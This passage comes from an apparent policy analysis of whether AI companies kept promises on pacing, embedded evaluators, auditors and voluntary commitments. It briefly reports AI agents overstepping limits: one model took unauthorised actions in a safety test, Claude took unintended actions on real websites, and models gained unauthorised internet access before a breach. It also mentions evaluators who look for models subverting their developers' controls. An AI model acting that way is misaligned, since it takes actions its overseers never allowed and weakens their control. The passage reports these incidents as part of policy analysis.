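Anthropic's first pause is limited as evidence in the same way. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, but it began doing this in April, before the incidents and the statement.

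On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In response, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This should make testing safer, but it does little to slow training.

The delay in pre-training the next model is closer to what Amodei called for, since it holds back a new generation of models and has a minimum length. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is testing before it uses a new model to help build others also has a minimum length. Both are small, and Lifland's forecasts suggest the 14-day wait would hardly delay automated research.

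Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer pauses "a good first step" but wanted predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which had helped organise the employees' statement.

### One project or the whole company?

A company can pause a project without slowing down much overall. After OpenAI restricted Astra in August, researchers moved most of the computing power this freed to other models. According to OpenAI's figures, the net drop in computing power was about 9% of what Astra-class models had been using, and a smaller share of all the training the company analysed.

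Even a complete stop makes little difference if it is short and the company is otherwise speeding up. Suppose a company stops all work for four weeks and moves at twice its old pace for the other 48 weeks of the year. It still makes as much progress as it would have made in 96 weeks at the old pace. It would have to stop for 26 weeks to keep the year's progress to what it was at the old pace.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic's scores on a benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the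 figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

These figures mostly cover the year before Amodei's essay, and METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October, less than seven weeks after he published it. They therefore don't show that Anthropic ignored the essay. But they do show that progress over the year was unusually fast despite a pause of several weeks in the summer. A similar assessment in autumn 2027 would be a much better test of whether Anthropic slowed down.

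OpenAI's new monitoring, which it presents as a safety measure, may have slowed its research more than the two-week pause did. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If a team's computing power were fixed and all its work needed monitoring, the team could do about 17% less work (1 − 1/1.2) for as long as the monitoring was required.

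OpenAI had not delayed its research goals. In early September it announced that it had met its target of building an "automated research intern", and it was still working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*).

### How the promise of embedded evaluators turned out

Anthropic moved faster than OpenAI. Amodei had committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators (quoted in Gyges). The company announced METR's new access 33 days later and said it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face (Anthropic). METR had been working there since 12 August on its study of acceleration, so some access predated the promise. That study used about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff, who held roughly 15 interviews. This gives some support to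 Gyges's complaint that METR is too small to check a company with thousands of employees.

OpenAI took 65 days to announce its first group, and the terms are tighter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave or work internally. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert their developers' controls (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Depending on the assessment, the assessors can see unreleased models, source code and training data, far more than outsiders could see a few years ago.

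Several AI safety researchers told NPR that this still fell far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk in any depth (MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Employees may be especially wary of this after the October dismissals.

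Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

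Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. That seems right, because evaluators who lose access after six weeks and can't read Slack or talk freely to staff are not much like employees. But this is a first phase, and OpenAI could still meet the pledge by widening the programme.

None of the four organisations is assigned to check how fast OpenAI is developing AI, which is a bigger gap for anyone interested in pacing. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. METR has at least studied pace at Anthropic, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

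The evaluators' independence is a problem at both companies. In September more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down. Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI will be the company's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Anthropic's choice of Accenture raises a similar concern, because the two companies announced a large business partnership in December 2025.

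### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI had promised little about pace, so there was little to check. The White House accord has begun to change that. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the six companies in the accord had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Missed deadlines will be easy to spot, though an auditor could make a company more careful without slowing it down.

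Meanwhile, the companies kept competing. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked it behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people had set up accounts with Muse in a month and a half. This fits his stated view that delay is dangerous and that many people should have access.

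Google's run of releases is weak evidence that it has acted inconsistently with Hassabis's support for pacing, because the number of releases is a poor measure of progress. A company can sell four versions of one underlying model, or release nothing for a year while its internal models improve rapidly. The amount of computing power each company uses to make its models more capable would be a better measure, but none of the five regularly publishes it.

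### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic went public on 19 November, selling about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI was also preparing an offering, but its timetable had slipped towards 2027. Google's parent company and Meta have been public for many years.

Selling shares makes slowing down harder in some ways, because investors expect growth. Fortune reported that Anthropic's filing also listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A company could use that capacity to serve customers or do safety research while improving its models more slowly. But a company that expected to need much less computing power would be unlikely to commit to spending so much.

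A share offering also adds legal risk to some statements, because investors can sue over misleading claims in the filing. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The legal risk makes this statement more informative than a similar remark in an interview. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's report suggests Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.

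### What the companies tell legislators

Lobbying is a useful check on public statements because it shows which rules a company will accept when they might become law. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the September call for a pacing framework, accused technology companies of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. For example, he said OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts (Axios).

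OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. OpenAI's Dean Ball said he would prefer the company to have such a policy and called its absence "the big issue". Ball's comment is candid, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would oppose compulsory audits.

OpenAI may have lobbied for amendments because it prefers a federal framework, which it has argued for, to 50 sets of state rules, or because a particular bill was badly written. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI was supporting at least one bill in September. Judging Bores's charge properly would require knowing which amendments OpenAI's lobbyists asked for. The charge would be weak if they wanted to replace state audits with equally strict federal ones. It would be stronger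 if they wanted audits to remain voluntary, because OpenAI could then invite evaluators in this year and send them away the next.

Bores sponsored one of the state laws in question, so he has an interest in portraying its opponents as hypocrites. In addition to OpenAI's lobbying, Anthropic reportedly lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, although Amodei now wants Congress to require embedded evaluators.

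### The promises of 2023

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as safety testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 had done.

The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. For each question, they searched only documents the company had published by the end of 2024, not news reports or leaks. A company got one point if they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

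OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which by then included Meta and Amazon, took the top six places.

The 16 companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17% across its three questions. Eleven earned no points on it, including Meta and Nvidia, which both signed the 2026 accord.

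A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the score counts only the security measures a company has described publicly. A company that takes all the required measures but describes only a third of them would score 33%, the same as a company that takes only a third and describes them all. Companies also have good reasons not to publish details of how they guard their model weights, since a thief could use those details. And some signatories mostly don't develop their own models, so they may have had few weights to protect.

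A high score can also mislead, because a company can publish a policy and follow it badly, or get credit for something it would have done anyway. OpenAI scored 83% but still had the failures behind the Hugging Face breach. A team noticed models getting unauthorised internet access in late May, but the warning signs didn't lead to an adequate response. The study is much better evidence about what companies disclose than about whether they comply. Still, Wang and colleagues found that more than a year after most companies made these promises, the public often couldn't tell whether they had kept them.

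### What makes a promise checkable?

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to the company making them and publicly verifiable, for example through a report six months later. They note that voluntary measures carry no penalties. A promise about pacing is easiest to check if it names an action and a date, lets outsiders see whether the company acted, and has consequences if the company fails.

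| Promise | Named action | Date | Outside observer | Cost for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House commitments | Often vague | None | None | Bad publicity at most |
| Endorsing the July 2026 statement | None for the company | None | None | None |
| Altman's pledge on evaluators | Yes, but "employee-like" is open to interpretation | None | The evaluators themselves | Bad publicity |
| Anthropic's delay in pre-training | Yes | January 2027 at the earliest | METR, if it can see training plans | Bad publicity |
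| Auditors under the White House accord | Yes | 31 December 2026 | The White House | Unclear while the accord is voluntary |

The recent promises are better than the older ones, mainly because they name actions and sometimes dates. The consequences for breaking them, shown in the last column, have improved least. A company that breaks its word risks embarrassment, but it may accept that if a rival is about to take the lead.

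Altman could have made his September pledge much easier to check. For example, OpenAI could have promised to give two organisations with no financial ties to it the same access to Slack, code and staff as its own safety researchers, starting by 1 December and lasting at least a year. Every three months, the organisations would publish the share of OpenAI's computing power going to capability research. If OpenAI withdrew their access, it would not start a new frontier training run until it restored that access. The last condition would be the hardest to get a company to accept while its rivals remain free to train new models.
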